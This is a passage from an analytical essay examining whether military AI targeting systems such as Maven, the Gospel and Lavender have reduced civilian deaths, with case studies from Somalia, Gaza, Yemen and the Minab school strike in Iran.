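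The increase in strikes is too large to be due to chance, but chance could easily explain the increase in the rate, because the groups are so small. The rate rose from one in seven of the earlier strikes, or about nine, to one in five of the later ones, or about 31. A single strike that killed 20 people would account for the whole rise in deaths per strike.

Above all, the comparison can't isolate the effect of AI because the US government loosened its rules on strikes in the same year. Before 2017, US forces needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. In March 2017, President Donald Trump relaxed this requirement for part of Somalia by declaring it an "area of active hostilities" (The Intercept, 2019). General Donald Bolduc, who had commanded US special operations forces in Africa, said the burden of proof changed dramatically.

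Looser rules would probably raise both numbers in the calculation, because commanders can approve more strikes and can do so with more doubt about who is there. Amnesty International counted 34 US strikes between the declaration and the end of 2017, more than in the previous five years combined. The surge therefore began months before Maven reached Baledogle. Those months fall in the table's "before" period, so the table does not compare strict rules with loose ones.

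According to Bot Mutiny, Shabibi also acknowledges that the administration let officers lower down the chain of command approve strikes and that the military used more private contractors. Either change could have raised the number of deaths without any software. It is equally possible that Maven prevented some deaths while the looser rules caused many more.

The early software was probably too inaccurate to prevent many civilian deaths. Citing Manson's book, Bot Mutiny reports that the first models detected objects with less than 30 per cent accuracy in unfamiliar terrain and uncertain conditions, and sometimes less than 10 per cent. These figures may not apply to Somalia, where the training footage came from. A review of Manson's book in Inside Story describes a team that wanted above all to save soldiers' lives and seems to have given little attention to civilian casualties.

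A different choice of years reverses the result for deaths per strike. Garowe Online's *Under Trump, US military Ops in Somalia caused mass civilian deaths* reports an earlier Airwars tally by presidency, which includes ground operations. Under George W. Bush and Barack Obama, it lists 67 actions and at least 59 civilian deaths, or 0.88 per action. Under Trump's first term, most of which came after Maven's arrival, it lists 276 actions and at least 134 civilian deaths, or 0.49 per action. Supporters of AI could cite the near-halving of the rate, and critics could cite the more than doubled death toll, but neither figure shows that AI caused the change.

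The number of deaths is also uncertain. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* gives 91 to 167 civilian deaths across all years for incidents that the US has confirmed or that at least two credible sources reported. The 25 and 79 deaths in Shabibi's comparison add up to 104, already more than the lower figure, so the comparison seems to include claims with weaker evidence. According to an analysis on Hiiraan Online, a Somali news site, Airwars attributes some strikes to the United States based only on a general reference to "international partners", which could mean other forces active in Somalia.

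Other monitors found far fewer deaths. Airwars' *Somalia* page reproduces a Bureau of Investigative Journalism count of 45 strikes and 2 to 11 civilian deaths in 2018, which falls entirely within the "after" period. That is at most 0.24 deaths per strike, about half the rate in Shabibi's "after" column. New America estimated 2 to 18 civilian casualties from 2017 to 2019, according to Defense One.

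Shabibi concludes, more modestly than the headline, that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, and the figures support this. They do not show that Maven caused any deaths in Somalia, though it did play a part in a 2019 strike that killed two farm workers near Barisha in Syria. Palantir, which builds the Maven Smart System, told Airwars and The Intercept that the technology was critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". The company may be right about the present system, which is far more capable than the 2017 software, but it would need data on civilian deaths to support the claim.

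### What guided bombs did for civilians

Guided bombs have a longer record than AI. They land much closer to their targets than unguided bombs, so an air force no longer has to flatten a district to destroy one factory in it. That is a humanitarian gain compared with the Second World War, when bombing killed hundreds of thousands of civilians. Better guidance explains only part of the difference, though, because governments in that war also bombed cities on purpose.

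The air war against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria, which began in 2014, shows how many civilians can still die when an air force relies on guided weapons. The US-led coalition has acknowledged killing 1,417 civilians, while Airwars estimates at least 8,300, including at least 1,600 in the Syrian city of Raqqa. Much of the fighting took place in cities where families were trapped alongside the fighters, and a bomb that accurately hits a building and brings it down also kills the civilians sheltering inside.

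That happened in Mosul in March 2017, when a US strike supposedly aimed at Islamic State snipers brought down a building. The US later accepted that 105 civilians had died. In other cases, the attackers misunderstood what they were attacking. Hathaway and Khan (2024), in *"Mistakes" in War*, recall that in 2015 US forces killed 42 staff and patients at a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Afghanistan, which the American commander said they had struck by mistake. Better weapon guidance could not have prevented that mistake, and in Mosul it would have helped only if the commander had also chosen a smaller weapon or known that families were inside.

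The 2025 US campaign against Yemen's Houthi movement fits the arithmetic closely. US forces carried out more than 1,000 strikes in seven weeks. Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) puts the civilian death toll at 224 or more, nearly as many as in the previous 20 years of US strikes in Yemen. That is about 0.22 civilian deaths per strike, well below the rate in either column of the Somalia table.

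Most of those deaths came from a handful of attacks. In a report to Congress that became public in August 2026, the Pentagon accepted that it had killed 80 civilians at the port of Ras Isa and 68 at a detention centre. These 148 deaths are about two-thirds of Airwars' minimum for the whole campaign. Hundreds of strikes may kill nobody, so an average can hide the decisions that matter most. Software that made those strikes slightly safer would save fewer civilians than one officer who refused to approve the attack on the port.

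Ras Isa also shows the limits of accuracy. The US meant to attack the port, and most of the dead were port staff. Human Rights Watch called the attack an apparent war crime. A court might or might not agree, but better aim and better object recognition could not settle whether the US should have attacked a port full of workers.

### Harm that better targeting would not prevent

*Speed, Scale and Disregard* (McAvoy, Rogers and Gillard, 2026), written for the Norwegian Refugee Council, an aid organisation, examines how civilians come to harm in six current conflicts, in Gaza, Iran, Lebanon, Sudan, Ukraine and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. It finds that armed forces are delivering more strikes, faster, with less rigorous vetting and against a wider range of targets. It also reports that AI-assisted systems produce targets faster than people can validate them. The 27,800 names in the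 earlier example show how quickly such systems can produce targets.

Drones are now the largest cause of civilian deaths in several of the six conflicts, and more than 100 states and dozens of armed groups have them. But a person can steer a drone remotely without any AI, so this doesn't show that AI is the largest cause. McAvoy and colleagues mention reports of at least one case in which a drone with AI on board apparently selected a target without human oversight. They don't estimate how many deaths AI has caused or compare forces that use AI with forces that don't.

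Drones have made accurate strikes cheap, and better aim makes an attack more deadly when a force means to hit civilians, such as those in a market. In Sudan, at least 1,390 civilians died in the conflict in the first half of 2026, and drone strikes caused more than 80 per cent of the casualties, according to a UN press release, allAfrica's *Sudan* (2026). Drone operators can often see what they are about to hit, which should make it easier to spare civilians, but the UN Human Rights Office also found that the parties had been targeting civilians and civilian objects throughout the war.

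McAvoy and colleagues blame several other practices for civilian deaths, including sieges, large explosive weapons in populated areas and "double-tap" strikes, in which a second attack hits people who come to help after the first. Some forces also define military objectives so broadly that much of the economy qualifies. These practices are usually deliberate, so tools that correct mistakes would prevent few of the deaths they cause.

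Their other main finding is that the fighting in all six conflicts has damaged power stations, water systems, banks and telephone networks on a very large scale. When the electricity fails, so do water treatment, hospitals and the refrigeration of medicines. A night strike on a substation might kill nobody directly, and so count as zero in deaths per strike, yet people may die because of it for months afterwards. These later deaths are much harder to count. If AI makes it easier to find and hit targets like substations, deaths per strike could fall while the war becomes more deadly.

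### What the records leave out

The US is one of the few countries whose military publishes reports on the civilians it has killed, but its figures can't show whether AI has reduced those deaths.

In Somalia, the official count of civilian casualties was too low to be of much use. For more than a decade, Africa Command, which runs US operations on the continent, acknowledged only two civilian casualties from hundreds of air strikes and raids. They were a woman and a child killed in April 2018, and its first press release had counted them among five dead "terrorists". The Intercept (2020) obtained internal documents in which the command had tracked seven reports of attacks in the first half of 2019 that allegedly killed or wounded at least 18 civilians. The command acknowledged none of them. Because the official figures show almost no civilian casualties either before or after Maven, they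 could not show an improvement from AI.

The US has also been much readier to accept reports of civilian harm in some battles than in others. In the war against Islamic State, Airwars found that the US had accepted over a third of the alleged casualties in Mosul, but only 3 per cent of even the lowest estimates for Deir Ezzor in Syria. A researcher who relied on official figures might conclude that strikes had become much safer, when the military had only become less willing to accept the reports.

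Independent monitors have weaknesses too, as the disagreements over Somalia show. They rely heavily on local news and social media, which may miss remote villages or repeat false claims. But their estimates are not always higher than official ones, and the two can be similar when the military investigates seriously. For one of the 2025 strikes in Yemen, the Pentagon accepted five deaths where Airwars had counted three or four. For Ras Isa, the Pentagon's figure of 80 was close to Airwars' minimum of 84.

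Governments publish less information about some operations than they used to. DeCamp reports that Africa Command stopped publishing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025. The Pentagon's report on that year left out any civilian harm from its declared strikes in Nigeria and Syria. In *Autonomous military targeting*, Overton (2026) criticises Britain's defence ministry for failing to record civilian harm while it plans to use AI in targeting.

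Even with a perfect count of the dead, researchers would need to know which strikes used AI. That information is secret for most US strikes, and in at least one case the military said it didn't have it. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) investigated the death of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student in Iraq. He died in February 2024, on a night when the US attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. That month, the chief technology officer of Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, said publicly that Maven had helped identify the targets.

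The military later accepted that it had killed al-Rawi and sent his family a letter of condolence. When Airwars asked about AI, a spokesperson first replied that there was no indication that anyone had used it, then said that the military had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was one of the 85 that the officer had described. Airwars has read hundreds of the military's reviews of civilian harm and found none that examined the technology used to choose the target.

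This gap in the records would not be hard to close. The US agency that took over Project Maven already puts a standard notice on AI-generated intelligence products. If staff copied that notice into the file on each strike, investigators could compare strikes made with and without AI in the same month and under the same rules. The comparison will work only while forces still carry out enough strikes of both kinds, but Maven supported almost every US strike in Iran.

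## Does a larger supply of targets weaken restraint?

An air force has to find more targets to carry out more strikes. Yuval Shany and Yahli Shereshevsky, two Israeli law professors, argue that the difficulty of finding targets has helped to limit wars and that AI is removing that difficulty ("Military AI and the Specter of the Limitless War", in International Law Studies' *Artificial Intelligence, War, and International Law*, 2026).

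### Why lawful wars stayed limited

The law of war allows soldiers to attack enemy fighters, even those who are asleep or far from the front, as long as the attack also satisfies the rules on proportionality and precautions. If the enemy has 30,000 fighters, an army may target all of them under these rules. Shany and Shereshevsky call this permission a "license to kill".

The law of war gives armies a very broad permission to attack, but they have rarely used it in full because conscience, prudence and a shortage of known targets held them back. Shany and Shereshevsky call this strategic restraint, and they think the law has always assumed it. The permission did limited damage as long as no army could use all of it.

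AI lets an army find more targets. In Shereshevsky's illustration, the number would rise from 100 a year to 50 a day, a more than 180-fold increase. Armies used to be limited by how few targets they knew about. With more targets, restraint would have to come from morality and prudence, which may be weak when the two sides hate each other.

A larger supply of targets can increase destruction without anyone breaking a rule, because commanders assess proportionality one attack at a time. Suppose killing one fighter is important enough to justify one expected civilian death. A hundred such strikes a year would kill about 100 civilians, while 50 a day would kill more than 18,000 a year. A military lawyer could properly approve each one, because the law sets no maximum on civilian deaths for the war as a whole.

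Shereshevsky presents this as theoretical analysis, not an empirical finding. Its weak point is the assumption that a shortage of targets held armies back. The United States has long been able to destroy far more than it has chosen to. More targets make a difference only to an army that would have attacked more if it had known where to aim, as seems to have been true of Israel's army in Gaza.

### What the Gospel and Lavender reportedly did

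Israel's air force had run out of targets in earlier wars in Gaza. Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff, said in 2023 that analysts used to produce 50 new targets there a year, and that a new system produced 100 a day. His figures, which appear in a Washington Post investigation republished by the NZ Herald, are close to Shereshevsky's illustration. But Kohavi was boasting, and he was comparing a slow peacetime routine with the system running at full speed.

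The system, Habsora ("the Gospel"), searches intercepted messages, satellite images and social media for signs of tunnels, rockets and other military objects, and gives analysts the coordinates. A former military leader told the Post that it could do a week's work in 30 minutes, for example by spotting small changes in years of satellite pictures that might show where Hamas had buried a rocket launcher.

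+972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation published with the Hebrew outlet Local Call, relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war. They said that the Lavender system learns the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then rates almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they are to belong to either group's military wing. Being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant or frequently changing phones or addresses could raise a person's score. Four of the officers said that Lavender marked about 37,000 people at its peak.

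The "Where's Daddy?" tracking system alerted an officer when someone on the list came home, and the army could then bomb the house, usually at night. The officers said the army preferred to attack people at home because they were easiest to find there, and that it used unguided bombs on junior men to save the expensive ones.

They also described very little checking. About two weeks into the war, staff examined several hundred of the people Lavender had selected and judged that it had classified 90 per cent of them correctly. After that, officers could treat its output almost as an order. One officer, whom +972 calls B., spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the person was a man, and felt he added nothing except "a stamp of approval". The Post's sources said that reviewing a recommendation took between three minutes and five hours. They also said that before the war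 the army had required two pieces of human intelligence to confirm a name from Lavender, but that it cut this to one when the war began and in some cases attacked with none.

Staff checked people Lavender had already selected, so the reported error rate of 10 per cent is the share of its list that was wrong, compared with 35 per cent on the earlier list. The figure needs no further correction for the large number of civilians in Gaza, but it probably understates the errors. B. said that on days without enough targets "we attacked at a lower threshold", so people with lower scores became targets, including police officers and civil defence workers. Another source said that the training data had included such workers as examples of Hamas operatives. A check that used the same loose definition would have counted some of them as correct. Human Rights Watch (2024) also found that four digital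 tools the Israeli military used in Gaza, including Lavender, relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

Even so, mistaken identity can explain only a small part of the civilian deaths the officers described. One gave the example of a house containing one Hamas member and ten civilians. If the army bombed 100 such houses, killing everyone inside, and the man in ten of them was not a fighter, 1,010 civilians would die. Perfect software would prevent the deaths of those ten men and the 100 people living with them. The other 900 civilians would still die, because the army had chosen to attack men at home and accept the deaths of their families.

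### What the Israeli military denies

The Israeli military calls the central claims false. In *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing* (updated October 2026), the IDF (2024) describes the Gospel as a tool that suggests objects for an analyst to look into. The analyst must independently examine the basis for the suggestion, and an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target. A different officer, an operational commander, then decides whether to strike. The IDF describes Lavender as a database that cross-references existing intelligence, and says that being listed in it is never enough to make someone a target. Commanders must also assess proportionality for each strike rather than by category.

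The officers and the military disagree less than they seem to, because the military mostly describes its procedures and the officers describe what they did. Units can skip an independent check that the army requires. For example, one of the Post's sources said staff were supposed to start with Lavender and then do the intelligence work, but early in the war they halved that work and sometimes did none.

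One part of the IDF's denial is hard to accept. The IDF told the Guardian that it has no AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". But +972 obtained footage of a 2023 lecture in which the head of the military's data science and AI centre described a system that finds "dangerous people" by their resemblance to known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said. He added that people make the final decision, as the military still maintains. Three people familiar with Lavender separately told the Post that it scores how likely a person is to belong to a militant group.

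The amount of checking remains uncertain. The sources are anonymous, partly because describing military technology without permission is a crime in Israel, and some may have spoken to more than one outlet. Practice probably varied between units and from week to week.

The military's account fits Shany and Shereshevsky's theory better than the officers' account does, because the theory is about large-scale destruction that is entirely lawful. Gaza is an example of this if, as the military says, analysts checked every target and commanders weighed every strike. But if, as the officers say, they spent 20 seconds on a name and applied a fixed number of acceptable deaths to everyone on the list, they were probably breaking the rules on precautions and proportionality. Gaza would then show a different danger, that a large supply of targets can lead an army to break the law.

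### The rules that commanders set

In December 2024 the New York Times published an investigation based on dozens of military documents and more than 100 interviews, including over 25 with people who had helped approve strikes. According to Ynetnews's summary, the main change was an order issued at 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023, while Hamas's attackers were still inside Israel. The order gave mid-ranking officers the authority to strike thousands of targets, including junior fighters, and to risk up to 20 civilian lives in each strike.

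This was a civilian-harm threshold far above Israel's earlier ones, and above what the United States had allowed against Islamic State.

| Force and target | Civilian deaths accepted per strike | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Israel in 2014, senior militant | 1 | a former military legal adviser, in NZ Herald |
| Israel before October 2023, most strikes | none; sometimes 5, rarely 10 or more | Ynetnews |
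| Israel from 7 October 2023, junior fighter | up to 20 | Ynetnews |
| Israel in the first weeks, junior man on Lavender's list | 15 or 20, and for a time 5 | +972 Magazine |
| Israel from November 2023, low-priority target | half the earlier limit | Ynetnews |
| Israel during the war, some senior commanders | more than 100 | +972 Magazine, Ynetnews |
| United States against Islamic State, low-level commander | usually 0; 15 needed special permission | a US general, in +972 Magazine |

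Reuters' *Israeli military loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza war* reports that the order let the army attack ordinary fighters at home among their relatives and neighbours instead of waiting until they were alone outside. On 8 October another order allowed strikes to put no more than 500 civilians a day at risk in total. Commanders removed that limit two days later. Airwars' *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* reports that the Times showed the effect of the new rules using Airwars' documentation of 136 strikes that each killed at least 15 people.

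The Times also reported on two Israeli strikes aimed at Shaldan al-Najjar, a senior member of Islamic Jihad. Before bombing his house in 2014, the Israeli military telephoned the neighbours and dropped a small warning charge on the roof. Everyone left, including al-Najjar, and nobody died. On 10 October 2023 it bombed a house he was visiting without any warning, killing him and 20 members of his extended family, including a two-month-old baby. Software may have helped to track him there, but Israel had known who he was for at least nine years. The difference in 2023 was that it would accept more deaths to kill him.

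The military confirmed to the Times that it had changed its rules after 7 October. It said that the circumstances were unprecedented, that Hamas used civilians as human shields, and that its methods had remained lawful.

Sylvia (2025) argues that a military's operating procedures ultimately determine the effect of any AI it uses, and the order of events in Gaza supports this. According to +972, the army first decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as a target for assassination, whatever their rank. It then found that its staff could not identify tens of thousands of people by hand, and turned to Lavender to produce the additional targets commanders wanted.

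The software may still have encouraged them to keep asking. An officer called C. said that when a strike fell through, nobody cared, because 36,000 more targets were waiting. Another officer added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had dropped, and later thought this was a serious decision for someone of his rank. B. trusted a statistical system more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days before, which matches Arkin's argument for machines without anger. But B. also said, "The machine did it coldly. And that made it easier." The machine's lack of anger didn't restrain the people using it, some of whom described a mood of revenge.

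### The civilian share of the dead

Crawford (2025), writing for Brown University's Costs of War project, reports the Gaza health ministry's count of 67,075 dead by 3 October 2025 and notes that it may be a significant undercount. The ministry does not separate civilians from fighters, so calculating the civilian share requires another source's estimate of how many fighters died.

The best-known estimate comes from a secret Israeli military database. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Israeli data shows 83 pct of Gaza dead are civilians*, Israeli intelligence had listed 8,900 fighters as dead or probably dead by May 2025, when the ministry had counted more than 53,000 deaths. If those were the only fighters killed, about 83 per cent of the dead were civilians.

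The Israeli military told the Guardian that the figures were incorrect, but Daily Sabah's *83% of those killed in Gaza civilians* reports that it did not say which ones. A more serious problem is that a list of identified fighters leaves out any fighters Israel killed but did not identify, which would make the civilian share lower. Israel's public claims of fighters killed were much higher than 8,900, but erratic. +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians* says they fell from 13,000 to 12,000 in February 2024, rose to 17,000 that August, fell to 14,000 two months later, and then rose to about 20,000. If 20,000 of the 53,000 dead were fighters, 62 per cent would be civilians. An undercount of the dead could raise that share if most of the uncounted were civilians.

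None of these figures isolates the effect of AI, since they include deaths from shelling, ground fighting and strikes on targets that people had found. The later part of the war also makes it harder to blame the civilian share of deaths on Lavender. +972's sources said that by April 2024 the army had stopped mass-producing junior targets to bomb at home. The Guardian's *Civilians made up 15 of every 16 people killed by Israel* (2025) cites data from the conflict monitor ACLED that put the civilian share at about 94 per cent in the offensive that began in March 2025. Israel may have been using other AI tools by then, but a very high civilian share evidently did not depend on the bombing of junior men at home that the officers described.

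### Would Israel have bombed as much without AI?

Shereshevsky leaves this question open, and the evidence so far points both ways.

Several facts suggest a determined army would have found something to bomb even without AI. The first days of strikes drew on a bank of targets compiled over years, although the Gospel, in use since 2021, may have added to it. When that bank ran low, commanders could have lowered their standards for human analysts, as they did for the software, or hit targets that required little intelligence. One of +972's sources said the army toppled evacuated high-rises just to cause destruction. Yuval Abraham, the journalist who wrote the Lavender investigation, has said that in earlier wars the military bombed the same places twice when it ran out of new ones. In the Second World War, air forces flattened whole cities without a list of people to target.

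The timing also weakens the case against Lavender. The army reportedly approved its wide use about two weeks into the war, but an officer called E. said the mass bombing of junior militants happened only in the first week or two. If both accounts are right, most of that bombing came before officers had permission to rely on Lavender. However, another source remembered the list growing to tens of thousands some weeks later, when ground troops had entered Gaza. The officers' memories are too inconsistent to settle the matter.

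But two people familiar with the campaign told the Post that the Gospel let it continue without interruption after the target bank ran low. Without the software, the campaign might have paused, or at least slowed in its second month. Attacking junior fighters by name would also have been much harder. B. said Israel had not routinely tracked them before the war and did not know who they were. The old procedure required at least two independent sources, a senior officer and a military lawyer for each target, which was manageable for a few dozen commanders.

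Finding the names was a bigger obstacle than checking them. The Post reports that about 300 soldiers staffed the target centre around the clock. If each had reviewed names for eight hours a day, at five hours per name, they could have checked all 37,000 in about 11 weeks. At 20 seconds per name, they would have needed less than an hour. The army could therefore have checked Lavender's list properly if it had accepted a slower war, but without Lavender it would never have finished drawing up the list at anything like Kohavi's peacetime rate.

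Without AI, Israel would probably still have bombed Gaza very heavily, but it would have killed fewer junior fighters, and fewer of their families, in their homes. AI made such attacks practical on a large scale, and commanders decided how many civilians each one could kill. Supporters may reply that removing fighters faster shortens a war, as Blaise Misztal of the Jewish Institute for National Security of America told the Post. This war was still going on two years after it began, so the speed at least did not bring a quick end.

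The way the bombing slowed partly supports Shany and Shereshevsky's claim that scarcity restrains armies. E. said the army stopped attacking junior militants mainly to save bombs, because it feared a second war with Hezbollah in Lebanon. The Times reported that Israel cut its use of bombs from November 2023 to conserve them, amid international outrage. +972's sources said American pressure also played a part. Once targets were no longer scarce, munitions and foreign support became the limits. AI therefore removes one material restraint but not all of them, though cheap drones may weaken the limit on munitions too.

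Israel's records may be no more useful on this question than the US military's were in Iraq. A former official told the Post that reports to senior commanders did not show whether a recommendation came from an algorithm or a human source. An article in *JUSTICE*, an Israeli-based legal journal, argues that until data show otherwise, AI may turn out to help commanders obey the law. That is possible, but the same gap undermines this defence, because an army that does not record where its targets come from cannot produce the data.

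### A stricter rule for AI-assisted strikes

If AI removes a limit that the law implicitly relied on, one response is to write a new limit into the law. Shany and Shereshevsky consider several measures, including building restraint into the software and changing the law on when states may go to war. Shereshevsky singles out one remedy, a stricter proportionality rule, which comes in two versions.

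Under one proposal, the law would presume an AI-assisted strike illegal if planners expected it to kill more than a set number of civilians, and the attacker would have to show that it was legal. The other proposal would allow AI-assisted strikes that endanger civilians only against high-value targets.

Gaza offers some evidence that a low limit on civilian deaths restrains attacks. B. recalled that when the limit for strikes on junior targets fell from 15 to five, it became "really difficult for us to attack", because the army could not bomb a house if the whole family was at home. Commanders then raised the limit again, which would have been harder if it had been set by law.

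Yet a threshold limits the harm from each strike, not the number of strikes, which worries Shany and Shereshevsky. With a limit of five civilian deaths per strike, an army could still carry out 10,000 strikes that each killed four civilians. Officers may also read a limit as an allowance. Michael Schmitt, a professor at the US Military Academy, suggested that mid-level officers could have mistaken the cap of 500 civilians a day for a quota. Dorsey (2025) insists in *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting* that attackers must exhaust their precautions before and during the proportionality assessment. A strike expected to kill four people would therefore be unlawful if the attacker could feasibly have waited until the house was empty.

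An army can also exceed its threshold without knowing it if it underestimates how many civilians are near a target. The Times reported that Israel often estimated this number from mobile phone activity across a wide area, instead of watching the targeted building as it had in earlier wars.

Restricting AI-assisted strikes to high-value targets deals more directly with the number of strikes. Most of the people on Lavender's list were junior, so the rule would have barred the army from attacking them at home, but not on the battlefield. Shereshevsky acknowledges the difficulty of deciding who counts as high-value. An army under pressure to find targets can stretch that category, as Israel reportedly stretched the definition of a Hamas operative.

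Either version would also need a definition of "AI-assisted", which armies would have a strong reason to dispute. Israel already describes Lavender as a mere database. If the definition covered every kind of software, the rule would penalise armies for using alerts that warn a crew about children near a target. The rule would make more sense if it applied only when software first proposed the target or supplied evidence without which the attack would not have gone ahead.

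The strongest objection is that a stricter rule rewards an enemy who hides among civilians. If the limit were five, a Hamas commander would be safer in a building with six civilians than in one with four, and would have a reason to keep the extra two there. Shereshevsky accepts that the remedy would work only if it did not encourage this. Israel says that Hamas already operates from homes, schools and hospitals, and +972's sources partly agreed.

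Ordinary proportionality has the same flaw, since a commander surrounded by civilians is always harder to attack lawfully. But today nobody can say in advance exactly how many civilians would make an attack unlawful, and publishing a limit would give commanders that number. Making the limit a presumption helps a little, because an attacker could still justify exceeding it to strike an important commander, so the commander could not rely on a crowd for protection.

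The objection has less force against the high-value rule. The army could still attack senior commanders, who gain most from hiding, under the ordinary law. The rule would mainly protect junior fighters, whom one Israeli officer called "garbage targets" because they mattered so little to the fighting. Many of them are at home because they live there, and the army can attack them when they come out to fight. Some would get away and later kill someone, and Israel would have to weigh those deaths against the families the rule would spare.

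## Could better AI have prevented the Minab school strike?

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, a US strike hit a primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. American planners had apparently mistaken the school for a military building. This was a different kind of failure from those in Gaza, where Israeli commanders decided in advance how many civilian deaths they would accept. US forces were already using the Maven Smart System at the time of the Minab strike, although supporters of military AI expect it to prevent this sort of misidentification.

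### The school and the missiles

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood beside a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Satellite images from 2013 show the two in a single compound. By 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. A satellite image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings, according to a Bloomberg investigation summarised in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026). The school also had a website and appeared on Google Maps.

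A United Nations fact-finding mission on Iran reported in September that US Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school twice between 10.30 and 11.30 in the morning, according to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026). After the first missile hit the lower floor, children went upstairs, and the second missile killed many of them there. Investigators counted seven detonation points across the school and the base. They concluded that the school building was "the intended point of impact". The attack was therefore precise in the narrow sense that the missiles hit their aim point, and more accurate missiles would not have saved anyone.

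Counts of the dead range from 156 to at least 175. Iranian authorities told the New York Times that at least 175 people had died (Human Rights Watch, *Iran*, 2026), while Iranian state media put the toll at 168 (Gulf News, *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*). The UN mission's figure is at least 156. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that the prosecutor in Minab counted 156 dead, including 120 schoolchildren and 26 teachers, and that independent investigators counted 157, including 123 children. The Associated Press describes the attack as the deadliest reported strike of the war (*As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*, The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

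### What officials have confirmed

The Pentagon opened a formal inquiry in March under a general from outside the chain of command involved. An unnamed official told NPR that the inquiry would establish "not if this happened, but how this mistake happened", according to Lawfare. On 10 March the White House said the Pentagon would release a full report, according to Amnesty International USA. In July KEYT, a local US broadcaster, reported that, according to members of Congress, the general had submitted a first version in April and Central Command had held on to it since.

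The Pentagon repeatedly delayed publishing the findings. In June, Reader Supported News' *Pentagon* carried a report that the Pentagon might classify them. In July, senators sent a letter, published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026), demanding the complete report and an unclassified version within a week. In September, officials told Bloomberg that the report had been nearly complete for months, while a Pentagon spokesperson said that the incident was still under investigation. In October, the press reported that the Pentagon would withhold the findings until after the November elections. It does not appear to have published them since.

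The clearest official statement came on 19 May, when Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said the Pentagon's inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile, according to Shalev. President Trump had blamed Iran in March and later said, "Mistakes are made; war is nasty."

The UN mission went much further, finding reasonable grounds to believe that the US had committed a war crime by attacking recklessly while aware of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building. This finding isn't legally binding, and the White House and the State Department reject it. The mission used interviews, satellite images, videos and analysis of the munitions, but Shalev reports that Washington never answered the mission's three letters. The mission's evidence is therefore stronger on where the missiles landed than on what American officers knew. Iran's state broadcaster Press TV reports in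 *Iran says lawsuits filed in US, four European countries over US attack* (2026) that Iran has also taken its evidence to foreign courts.

Almost everything known about how the mistake happened comes from unnamed officials who spoke to journalists. They agree that the data were old but disagree about how much AI mattered. They may also want to protect their own offices, which gives intelligence officers a reason to blame commanders for haste and commanders a reason to blame the database or the software.

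### How the school stayed on the target list

An intelligence analyst noticed in 2019 that the site had changed. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report, says the analyst recorded the changes in a digital tool that wasn't linked to the official target database. The note never reached the people who planned the strike. Other staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated its database entry.

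The target database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s, and staff still enter much of its data by hand. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which oversees it, is supposed to replace it with an automated system called MARS, but MARS is years behind schedule. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to MIDB. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had already pointed out long-standing problems in 2020. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data were already 10 or 20 years old.

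According to the New York Times, the images of the school used for the strike were seven years old. If so, they dated from about 2019, by which time the school had its own entrance and a playground. Their age alone would then not explain the mistake, because an analyst who looked closely should have seen a school. Either nobody looked closely, or someone trusted the label in the database over the images.

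The Defense Intelligence Agency passed its data to Central Command, whose officers used it to produce the missiles' target coordinates. Investigators told the Times in March that they did not yet fully understand how the wrong information had been passed along, Gizmodo reports. Early accounts differed on what the planners thought they were hitting. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), one person told the Washington Post that the building was on the target list as a factory, while another mentioned an arms depot in the same area.

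Some people had apparently warned that the intelligence was out of date. CNN reported in July that analysts had been unable to update all of it before the strikes began. According to Common Dreams, two of CNN's sources said that senior commanders ignored the warnings out of "expediency", because they did not want to delay the target lists. This is the most serious of the anonymous claims, since it bears directly on the UN mission's finding of recklessness. But a general warning about old files is weaker evidence of recklessness than a warning about this building would be.

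Target vetting, in which intelligence staff check whether the information behind a target is accurate, might have caught the error even then. US targeting doctrine makes vetting optional, but a former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip it for strikes on the first day of a new campaign. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether anyone requested vetting. If nobody did, commanders left out the step most likely to save the school. But if the target was vetted and the error still got through, making vetting compulsory is a less promising fix.

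### What Maven did in Iran

In Iran, Maven helped with most of the steps between finding a target and striking it. It combined data, proposed targets, identified the unit best placed to strike each one, and drew up plans of attack, including which munitions to use. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, described these functions at a Palantir conference in March, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

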